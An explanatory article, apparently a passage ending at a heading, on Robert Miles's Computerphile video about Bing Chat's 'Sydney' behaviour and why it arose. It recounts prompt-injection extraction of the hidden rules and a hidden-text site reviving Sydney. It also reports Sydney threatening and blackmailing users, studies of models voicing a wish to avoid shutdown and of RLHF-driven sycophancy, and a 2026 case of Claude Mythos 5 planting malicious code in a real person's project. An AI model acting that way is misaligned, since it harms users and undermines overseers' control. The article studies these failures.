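# Robert Miles on Computerphile, "Bing Chat Behaving Badly" (2023), and what Sydney showed about alignment

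## The video and the chatbot it was about

Computerphile's *Bing Chat Behaving Badly* (2023) is a 25-minute video about Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. Computerphile is a YouTube channel about computer science that mostly features conversations with people in the field. The speaker is Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher who explains AI safety to a general audience there and on his own YouTube channel. In the weeks after the launch, users posted conversations in which Bing Chat insulted them, threatened them or argued with them over plain facts, sometimes calling itself Sydney. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, and people soon used it for the character that appeared when the chatbot misbehaved.

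This account of the video relies on Summify's *Bing Chat Behaving Badly*, a machine-made summary that is a better guide to the topics Miles raised than to his wording or emphasis. According to the summary, he found Bing Chat much worse behaved than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, and he proposed several causes. A language model builds each new piece of text on what it has already written, so a small slip can lead to larger ones as the conversation goes on. ChatGPT had also been trained on human ratings, which discourages habits such as endless repetition, and Bing Chat behaved as if it had received less of that training or a weaker form of it. Miles suspected that Microsoft had rushed because it was racing Google, and a race rewards the company that skimps on safety. The guess about training matters most for what can be learned from Sydney, because if Microsoft left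 most of that training out, the episode is evidence about the danger of leaving it out but not much evidence about how well it works.

Miles also considered that Bing Chat might run on a different, larger model than ChatGPT, possibly GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He recorded the conversation on 3 March, and Computerphile published it on 24 March, with a description that gave the recording date and noted that AI moves quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing Chat ran on it, as Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported. Viewers could therefore look up the answer by the time the video came out. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4* described the fact as largely assumed beforehand. The confirmation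 did not settle how the model had been trained.

The gap between the two dates still causes some confusion. *Curb your AI safety* (Lethal Intelligence) places what is probably this video a few days after GPT-4's release, which is when it was published, but Miles had recorded it earlier. Viewers also had easier access to the chatbot than he'd had. By 16 March, according to Chris Morris (2023) in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*, the wait had shrunk to almost nothing, and anyone curious could try it.

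### What kind of program Bing Chat was

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. The first stage of training aims only at prediction, and developers call the resulting model a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it will extend the opening of a news story and quite possibly follow an insult with another insult.

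To make the base model behave like an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as sample dialogues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly.

A company can also steer a model without training it, by placing hidden instructions before every conversation. These are usually called the system prompt, though Microsoft called them the "metaprompt". *The new Bing* (2023), a Microsoft document on the company's safety measures, gives the harmless example of an instruction to use the user's preferred language. It also lists what the model received each time a user typed something: the user's message, the recent conversation, the hidden instructions and the top search results. Microsoft used the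 name Prometheus for the whole system, which joined an early version of GPT-4 to Bing search.

The difference between training a model and instructing it matters to much of the later argument about Sydney. Fine-tuning and RLHF change the model itself, while hidden instructions change only its input text, which also includes the user's messages and any web search results.

### From the first complaint to the leaked instructions

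Microsoft had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. Steve Mollman (2023) retold the exchange for Fortune in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. According to Gupta, the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta spoke of reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted another reply from the same thread, "I am perfect and superior", and recognised the same argumentative behaviour that users elsewhere met three months later.

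Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them, so it was also unclear which model had written them. But Gupta posted the complaint before such screenshots became popular, so the resemblance to the later cases is hard to explain as imitation. Louise Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found a complaint from a second user, who wanted the bot removed or "fixed completely", and a customer service representative who asked whether this was a Bing issue. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaint of this type, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

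Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a "copilot for the web" and opened a preview, which it extended to people on a waiting list. A week later, Willison (2023) recounted in *Bing* that Dmitri Brereton had checked the examples in the launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a financial comparison of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon.

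Within days Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to get the chatbot to print its hidden instructions. OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) records the case. Prompt injection is text from a user or a web page that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. Ordinary software keeps its instructions apart from its data, but a language model receives both as one stretch of text, so a user's sentence can take effect as if the company had written it. In the video, Miles compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or a number.

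Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, soon repeated the trick by posing as an OpenAI developer and asking for the full "Sydney document". Under the rules he obtained, the chatbot had to present itself as Bing Search, keep the name Sydney secret, be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and avoid controversy. It also had to decline requests to see or change the rules, because they were "confidential and permanent". Willison rejected the possibility that the language model had invented the document because several people had extracted practically the same text by different approaches, and Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the instructions were real.

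### The conversations of February 2023

The argument over the year began on 12 February 2023, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked the chatbot where *Avatar* was showing, meaning the sequel, *The Way of Water*. The chatbot answered that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. The user asked for the date, and it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it wrongly changed the date to 12 February 2022 and said the user would have to wait about ten months for the film.

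The replies became steadily more hostile. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, it replied that it sounded "assertive". It called the user wrong, confused and rude, and itself "a good Bing". It finished with an ultimatum that the user either admit the mistake and apologise, drop the argument, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The page supplied buttons for the first two options. All this comes from screenshots, which Willison first thought looked like a prank. He judged them authentic because they fitted the other examples then coming out and because the account that posted them looked like an ordinary Reddit user's.

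Another Reddit user asked whether the chatbot remembered their previous session. It said yes and offered to recall the conversation, then produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, it wrote that it felt sad and scared, in long runs of sentences that began with the same few words, and eventually asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison, who reprinted the exchange, saw it as a model trained on a lot of bad science fiction predicting likely text, and warned against reading it as any kind of crisis.

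Five days after posting the chatbot's instructions, von Hagen asked it for its honest opinion of him and which mattered more, protecting its rules or not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name, found his posts about the leak, and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

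Part of this reply closely paraphrases the leaked instructions, including the offer to perform "a similar but harmless task", so the threat is mixed with material Microsoft had written. The reply also opens with the greeting that the chatbot was instructed to use only at the start of a conversation, so the threat was probably its first answer rather than the end of a long argument. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* quotes a reply to von Hagen that says much the same thing in different words, presumably from a separate attempt.

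TIME also reported that the chatbot threatened Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor. It wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and said it could also hack, expose and ruin him. The messages then disappeared, and others could see them only because Lazar had made a screen recording. The chatbot could not have carried out these threats, because it could only search the web and write text.

The most widely read conversation took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. He described it in the New York Times in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), and the paper printed the transcript. Roose had asked for much of the darker material. He brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, and asked the chatbot to describe its own as freely as it could. The answer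 cautioned that this was "not the real me", then listed wishes that included breaking its rules and being alive. When he pressed for the most extreme acts it could imagine, the reply mentioned making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter then replaced that message with an error notice.

After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose, unprompted, that it was Sydney and was in love with him. It claimed that he was not happily married and returned to the subject whenever he tried to change it. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice with links, followed by more declarations of love. He acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot in ways most people would not, and that his earlier questions might have made an unhinged reply more likely.

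Miles draws on only some of this. According to Summify's summary, he discusses the argument over the date, including the virus, and the leaked rules. The summary also mentions lost memory and extreme repetition, which suggests he covers the exchange about the previous session. He also describes a threatening message that was replaced by a fun fact about iguanas, which he takes as a sign that a second system was checking the chatbot's output. This sounds much like what Lazar recorded, but the summary doesn't name Lazar, von Hagen or Roose.

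### Microsoft's response

Microsoft gave its first explanation on 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of the preview. The company reported that 71 per cent of users had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. It also conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not designed. It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft thought most users would never run into this, because it required so much prompting. That fits Roose's two-hour conversation but not von Hagen's exchange, if that did go wrong at the first reply.

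Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, though the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. He said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He also mentioned that Microsoft might try limiting the length of conversations, and on 17 February it set a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question with its reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and the model no longer received the earlier conversation. Microsoft said that only about 1 per cent of conversations had run to 50 messages or more. The chatbot now politely refused to continue when users asked about Sydney or about its feelings.

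Microsoft began to loosen the limit within a week, first raising it to six turns. A later update noted this change and introduced a counter under each reply and a choice between "precise", "balanced" and "creative" answers. By the time Miles recorded the video on 3 March, a user could probably no longer have carried the *Avatar* argument through to its ultimatum in one session. Microsoft raised the limit further over the spring, and on 1 June 2023 it allowed 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

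## How a conversation with Sydney went wrong

Miles's explanation starts from the fact that a language model is autoregressive, meaning that it keeps continuing its own text. It keeps no separate record of which lines are well founded and which it just made up. If one speaker in the text has started to insult the other, the most likely continuation is more insults, even if the model wrote the first one. A small mistake can therefore grow. According to the summary of the Computerphile video, Miles thought that ChatGPT either corrected itself better than Sydney did or avoided such long detours.

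Chance also plays a part, because systems like Sydney usually pick each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. The same question can therefore lead to an argument with one user and a normal answer for another.

### The *Avatar* argument, line by line

The chatbot first made an ordinary mistake, saying that the release date of *The Way of Water* was in the future. According to the leaked instructions, the model's own knowledge ended in 2021, before the film came out. Once the chatbot had also correctly given that day's date, in 2023, its two claims contradicted each other, and the model could have continued by dropping either. It kept saying the film was not yet out and apologised for having said it was 2023.

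From then on the text was a dispute between someone who believed it was 2023 and someone who was sure it was 2022, and the model was writing the second person's lines. When the user mentioned the date on their phone, a speaker who was sure of 2022 would find fault with the phone. When the user suggested that Bing was new and so mistaken, the model wrote that Bing had been around since 2009 and could consult the news and the calendar. After that, it wrote replies blaming the user.

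The wording also became more fixed. In the version Willison reprinted, the last six replies all begin "I'm sorry, but", and the last three all contain "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." Near the end, the user mistakenly offered to give reasons why it was 2022, which was the chatbot's own position, and the chatbot still refused to listen. By then, its replies seem to have depended more on the pattern of earlier refusals than on what the user had written.

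The repetition is easier to see in the exchange about lost memories, because nobody was arguing. One of Sydney's replies has nine sentences in a row that begin "I feel sad because", followed by ten that begin "I feel scared because". Two sentences with the same opening make a third more likely, and after five or six a different opening would be surprising. Errors can therefore build up even within a single reply.

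Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive, described a more specific fault on Twitter, where he wrote that long conversations had "a tagging issue" and that the model was "confused who said what". A chat system marks each stretch of text as the user's or the chatbot's. If the model loses track of those marks during an argument, it continues the argument without clearly distinguishing the two sides. Parakhin added that users could write rude or strange messages for several turns until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying.

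His explanation fits the replies that echo a user's words. For example, the *Avatar* user wrote "trust me on this one" and the chatbot answered with the same phrase. It also fits Microsoft's remark that the model sometimes took on the user's tone. It explains less of the *Avatar* argument as a whole, because that user stayed polite and the model never mixed up the two sides, arguing to the end that the year was 2022.

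### How small risks add up

A made-up example shows why the length of a chat matters so much. If each turn has a 2 per cent chance of sending the conversation off course, and the model never recovers, the share of chats still on course after *n* turns is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is about 90 per cent after 5 turns and 55 per cent after 30.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same formula to long tasks and also solve it for the number of steps. If each step goes well with probability *p*, the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. With *p* at 0.98 per turn, half of the chats have gone wrong by turn 35. They stress that the formula assumes the risk of error is constant and the model doesn't correct itself, and they use it only to build intuition.

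Suppose that a chat that has gone off course has a one-in-five chance of recovering at each turn. The share of sound chats then settles where losses and recoveries balance, at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or about 91 per cent, instead of falling towards zero. The risk might also grow as the conversation goes on, which would make long chats much more likely to go wrong. The table compares the three cases, all with invented numbers.

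| Illustration | Sound after 5 turns | After 15 turns | After 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk per turn, no recovery | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| Risk starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 points per turn, no recovery | 89% | 59% | 22% |
| 2% risk per turn, one-in-five chance of recovery | 94% | 91% | 91% |

After five turns the three cases differ by only a few points, so a company that mostly saw short chats would have had trouble telling them apart. Parakhin said that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that Microsoft had only recently discovered the drift in long ones. The five-turn limit kept chats short enough for all three cases to look tolerable, and starting a new topic cleared the history. The limit did not make any single turn safer. If the model never recovered, the risk per turn would have had to fall from 2 per cent to about a third of 1 per cent to make the later 30-turn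 limit as safe as the five-turn limit.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models handled a long history better but still made more errors when it contained mistakes.

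The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have rewarded getting the task right over continuing the text, or that it may help that these models do not carry their old reasoning forward. The experiment supports the mechanism Miles described, but also shows that it does not affect every language model. Because the experiment tested only sums, it does not establish whether hostility builds up in the same way.

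Other work suggests that models often recover poorly from mistakes in conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them each request either all at once or in parts over several turns. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the request came in parts. The models guessed early at what the user wanted and then relied too much on the guess. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews evidence that models struggle to find their own errors but can often correct one when someone points to it. In the *Avatar* conversation, Sydney did not correct its error even though the user pointed to it repeatedly.

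### Rules, messages and web pages in one text

The hidden instructions might have kept the conversation on track, but they entered the model as text, along with everything else. Miles compared prompt injection to SQL injection, which programmers can reliably prevent by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can mark where the instructions end and the user's message begins, but the marks are also part of the input, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

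A rule therefore makes some replies more probable but doesn't make the others impossible. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) gives a harmless example. McGregor asked ChatGPT never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When he then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of an old musical joke, it replied with the phrase. Similarly, at the start of Roose's conversation, the chatbot refused to give its code name, but when Roose asked whether it was Sydney, it replied, "How did you know that?" People often answer a correct guess that way, which made the reply probable despite the rule.

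Web search added a third kind of text, written by neither Microsoft nor the user. Microsoft (2023) said it centred answers on high-ranking web content, and the ranking took account of relevance, quality, credibility and freshness. This content helps with facts, and Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reported that the company planned to send the model four times as much of it. But if a user asked about Bing Chat itself in mid-February 2023, the fresh and relevant pages were likely to be about Sydney insulting people.

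Before the chatbot called Marvin von Hagen a threat, the screen showed two searches, for his name and for "Bing Chat". The chatbot also accused an Associated Press reporter of committing a murder in the 1990s, apparently in response to the agency's earlier reports about the chatbot.

This created a loop. Users posted the strangest replies, news sites wrote about them, and the search engine found the articles. When someone then asked the model about itself, it received a description of a resentful chatbot called Sydney and could continue that character, which gave users something new to post. Although the model had no memory between sessions, it could find records of earlier ones on the web. A limit on turns could not prevent this, because a search can bring the material into the first reply. That may be part of what happened to von Hagen, although his question about the rules also made a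 bad reply more likely.

Later the site "Bring Sydney Back", made by Cristiano Giardina, used text hidden from visitors to make Bing Chat act as Sydney again. The stories could also reach other models through training data. On 2 August 2024 the Twitter user xlr8harder showed that the base model of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released that summer, could imitate Sydney in a rant about Roose. A base model can imitate many characters that people have written about at length, so this is weak evidence about how a finished assistant behaves, but it does show that imitating Sydney no longer required Microsoft's model or a live search.

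### Answers that disappeared

Miles suspected that a second system was checking the output. That would explain why some replies, such as the message to Roose about a deadly virus and the threats to Seth Lazar, vanished only after users had seen them. The chatbot displayed its text as the model produced it, so a checker that needed most of a message to judge it would often act too late.

A filter like this acts on the model's output without changing the model's tendencies. It seems to have reacted to weapons and blackmail, while the insults in the *Avatar* argument and the declarations of love to Roose stayed on the screen. A program that checks one message at a time would flag few sentences in either as dangerous. If a deleted reply stayed in the history that the system sent back to the model, the next reply would still build on it.

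### Did users write the play?

In a post on the AI Incident Database blog four days after the video came out, McGregor compared the chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy, who follows the rule "Yes, and" by accepting what a partner proposes and adding to it. In his view, the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of human speech on the internet can explain every reply in Roose's transcript.

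The transcript he reprints supports his argument well. Early on, Roose asked the chatbot whether there were any rules it wished it could change, and it said no. When he later asked about its shadow self, it first replied that it was "just a chat mode", then suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wished to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated those two wishes and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it wanted to change its rules, break them and make its own. Roose praised its honesty and told it to keep going. Each side took the other's last suggestion further, so it makes little sense to treat the final speech as a confession.

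The *Avatar* user, however, had only asked where a film was showing and hadn't proposed a scene. An actor following "Yes, and" would also have accepted the user's statement that it was 2023, but the chatbot repeatedly rejected it. McGregor's account can still cover this case, because he counts the chatbot's earlier lines among the things it builds on. But then the chatbot was building on its own mistake, which is very close to Miles's explanation. The improvisation view is strongest when the user introduces the drama, and a search engine that introduces drama itself is still faulty.

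### Does a persona drift?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this kind of change inside three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity as it wrote. They compared this with its activity when it answered as itself, which gave them a scale for how close any reply was to the usual helpful assistant. They then had other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long.

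The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was trying to break their rules. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature had this effect, and Roose sent many of those. In a separate test, models further from the assistant were more likely to answer harmful questions. When Lu and colleagues kept the internal activity within its normal range, harmful replies to prompts designed to change the persona fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of ability on their tests.

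Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the scale, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but little of how far the reply would move from the one before. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, which complicates the idea that errors simply pile up, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation so far. Roose's request for help with a garden rake fits both influences, since it brought back the helpful assistant for a few lines before the declarations of love returned. The *Avatar* argument fits less well, because practical questions kept these later models steady.

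Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that how a conversation develops depends on the model as well as the subject. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of the same model, the debates settled into a manner typical of that model, whatever the topic. When the models differed, one could shift the other towards its own manner. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, for example, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Sydney's wounded, repetitive manner appeared in very different conversations, which could mean that Bing Chat's model tended to settle into it. But all those chats had the same hidden instructions, which could also explain it.

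### A false belief in Claude Mythos 5

A case from 2026 at first resembles the *Avatar* argument, with higher stakes. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and described that person as simulated.

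In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They started the model from a summary of its earlier work, with 16 added clarifications indicating that the person was real and outside the exercise. In 25 runs, they asked the model after each turn whether the person was real. As the attack went on, the model answered more often that the person was simulated and gave more invalid reasons.

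New evidence does not seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had found during the runs and rated the findings as evidence against a link between the person and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and as evidence for a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favoured completing tasks also favoured reasoning that allows the work to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and say their evidence for its cause is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

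That would be a different cause from the one Miles proposed for Sydney. The design of the experiment is also evidence against a simple build-up of errors. The researchers had removed the model's earlier descriptions of the person as a "persona" from the summary, and the false belief still returned in a text that began by contradicting it. Sydney's false date didn't help it with any task, and the influence of its own earlier lines is enough to explain why the error persisted. In both cases a false claim became more entrenched as the text grew, but that similarity does not prove that the cause was the same.

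## Whether missing human-feedback training was the cause

In the Computerphile video, Miles guesses that Bing Chat had less RLHF than ChatGPT. That could explain why its conversations rarely recovered once they had gone wrong, because RLHF gives a model practice at recovering that ordinary fine-tuning does not.

### How human feedback changes a model

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is used in place of human raters at this stage because they could not judge so many answers.

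The reward model learns by predicting the raters' choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 88 per cent. Training reduces the preference loss, which is −ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer), averaged over all comparisons. The loss here is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. A wrong prediction therefore changes the scores much more than a right one.

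For the chatbot's own training, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here *x* is the user's message, *y* is an answer from the chatbot π, and E is the average over its answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. The KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, so that it doesn't begin producing strange text that happens to score well. A larger β weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

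The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the starting model insults the user in 10 per cent of replies, insults score 0, polite replies score 2, and β is 1. Training would then cut the share of insults to about 1.5 per cent.

Training on good sample dialogues gives the model few examples of a chatbot recovering from its own bad reply. In RLHF, the reward model scores the chatbot's own replies, including its mistakes, so training can discourage those mistakes directly.

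### Branwen's hypothesis

In February 2023 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in an online comment that Sydney was a GPT-4 model hastily fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. Willison (2023) linked to the comment in *19th February 2023* and wrote that it matched some of his own suspicions.

Branwen expected OpenAI to keep its years of user feedback, "the crown jewels", to itself and give Microsoft little more than a copy of a model. Microsoft would then have needed to build its own RLHF system, and ChatGPT had been out for only two and a half months. Supervised fine-tuning is far easier, so a team with a deadline would probably choose it. Branwen later noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described seeing Prometheus in the summer of 2022. That would have left about six months, which Branwen still thought was short.

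In March, Microsoft announced that Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, which proved Branwen right about the model. The announcement did not mention RLHF, so it did not confirm his inference about the training. But he added a note to his comment saying that Sydney had been confirmed as a GPT-4 without RLHF.

### Evidence from the conversations

The repetition is probably the best evidence for his view. Base models easily fall into loops like Sydney's, but ChatGPT rarely did, presumably because its human raters disliked them. Branwen also found Sydney's poetry closer to a base model's, since Sydney used more varied forms than ChatGPT and would attempt unrhymed verse, which ChatGPT generally avoided.

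Sydney's failure to recover is weaker evidence that it lacked RLHF. Branwen attributed the failure to training by imitation and noted that ChatGPT would recover from such a state. But the 2025 comparison found that later assistants with extensive training also got lost in long conversations, so a model can have RLHF and still fail in this way.

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. ChatGPT mishandled a few odd ones, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", but Sydney could discuss them without trouble. Branwen took this to mean that Sydney divided text into tokens differently, which suggests a newer model than the one behind ChatGPT. This supports the claim that Sydney was GPT-4, but it doesn't show whether anyone had trained that model with human ratings.

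Sydney's quarrels with users, such as its refusal to accept the date, could also suggest that it was closer to a base model. One participant in the discussion had tested OpenAI's models and found that some of those trained on human ratings tended to agree with the user, while none of the base models did. Branwen was cautious about this inference because people mostly posted the worst conversations, often without what came before, and Sydney was usually polite when asked ordinary questions.

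None of these signs can distinguish a model that never had RLHF from one that lost its effects. Branwen himself pointed out that supervised fine-tuning after RLHF might undo much of it. The fine-tuning dialogues could also have caused bad behavior themselves. Branwen suspected that Microsoft had reused conversations from its older chatbots, which would explain the emoji and the emotional tone. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) describes how fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave much more widely.

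### What Microsoft said about the training

Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI for Prometheus, said at the launch presentation that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". She said her team also had the model play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. The team adapted guidelines that language experts had written for judging such conversations, so that the model could label the results itself. The team used the labels to find gaps and test fixes.

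Branwen thought it telling that such a detailed account never mentioned RLHF. He also argued that a model with RLHF would not have produced thousands of violations so easily for the simulated user. But Bird described thousands of potentially harmful conversations without saying how many produced a harmful reply. Her word "fine-tuning" is also ambiguous. Branwen used it only for supervised training, but another participant in the discussion said people in the field often used it for RLHF as well.

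On 1 March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin wrote on Twitter that Bing Chat's new choice between precise, balanced and creative answers involved multiple changes, "including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." Branwen read this as a sign that RLHF was new to Bing Chat, but it could equally mean that Microsoft had used RLHF from the beginning and now offered several versions. In either case, at least part of Bing Chat had RLHF two days before Miles recorded the video, so the hypothesis can only apply to the model that people used in February.

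A later New Yorker article, which drew largely on people at Microsoft, contradicted Branwen by explicitly saying that the work on Prometheus had included RLHF. Branwen noted the contradiction but continued to call Sydney a model without RLHF, because the article's claim did not fit how Sydney had behaved. He also saw support for his view in reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training, though more training need not mean RLHF.

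The February model probably had less effective RLHF than ChatGPT, but the evidence does not show that it had none. Only OpenAI or Microsoft could settle that, by publishing how they trained the model.

### Were the failures harder to remove from a larger model?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who collected examples of Sydney's behaviour in February 2023, was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning seemed. He suggested several possible explanations. One, which he called the "scary hypothesis", was that Bing Chat used a larger model than ChatGPT, and that threats and similar behaviour are harder to remove from larger models. Another was that the companies had deliberately trained the model to play a different character and had chosen its personality badly.

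Hubinger cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 study he wrote with Ethan Perez and others. The researchers used language models to write large sets of questions, then compared the answers of models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. Larger models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion back and to express a wish to avoid being shut down. In Branwen's reading of the results, the biggest models expressed that wish about 60 per cent of the time even before any RLHF, while smaller ones stayed close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The study is now early work in the field, and its largest model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

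The study was also indirect evidence for his suggestion. It showed that some tendencies were stronger in larger models, but a stronger tendency is not necessarily harder to train away. The models were playing an assistant that had been trained to be helpful, without matching training to be harmless. In some tests, more RLHF made the tendency stronger. That is a problem with what the training rewarded, and it would not explain the behavior of a model that had not had RLHF.

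On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 in ChatGPT. This was a later version of the model behind Bing Chat, trained with RLHF, and users did not report a similar wave of threats and declarations of love. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT had different hidden instructions and did not search the web at the time, but it is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 was too large for the available training to fix. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, concludes that how excessive agreement changes with model size depends on the setting.

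Branwen's and Hubinger's explanations could both be partly true, since a larger model might have stronger unwanted tendencies and also have missed the training that would have reduced them. But they lead to different conclusions about RLHF. If Hubinger was right, Sydney was an early sign that RLHF works less well as models grow. Sydney showed what happens without RLHF if Branwen was right, and evidence about the method's limits has to come from models that were trained extensively with it. Branwen thought ChatGPT already provided such evidence in early 2023, because users had found many ways to make it break its rules.

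### What raters reward

Miles had explained one of those limits in a Computerphile video about ChatGPT in February 2023. According to Summify's *ChatGPT with Rob Miles*, another machine-made summary, he pointed out that RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Raters who can't check a fact, or who don't know the structure of a sonnet, may reward an answer that only looks right. The model can then learn to write something plausible when the right response is "I don't know". In Miles's account, the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a model can get better at satisfying it while getting worse at the real task.

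The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which AI systems were trained on feedback. The training made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but it did not make the answers more accurate.

People may also prefer a flattering answer when no difficult fact is involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In its experiments, 1,604 participants rated the flattering answers as better and had more trust in the model that gave them. A model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter.

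### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

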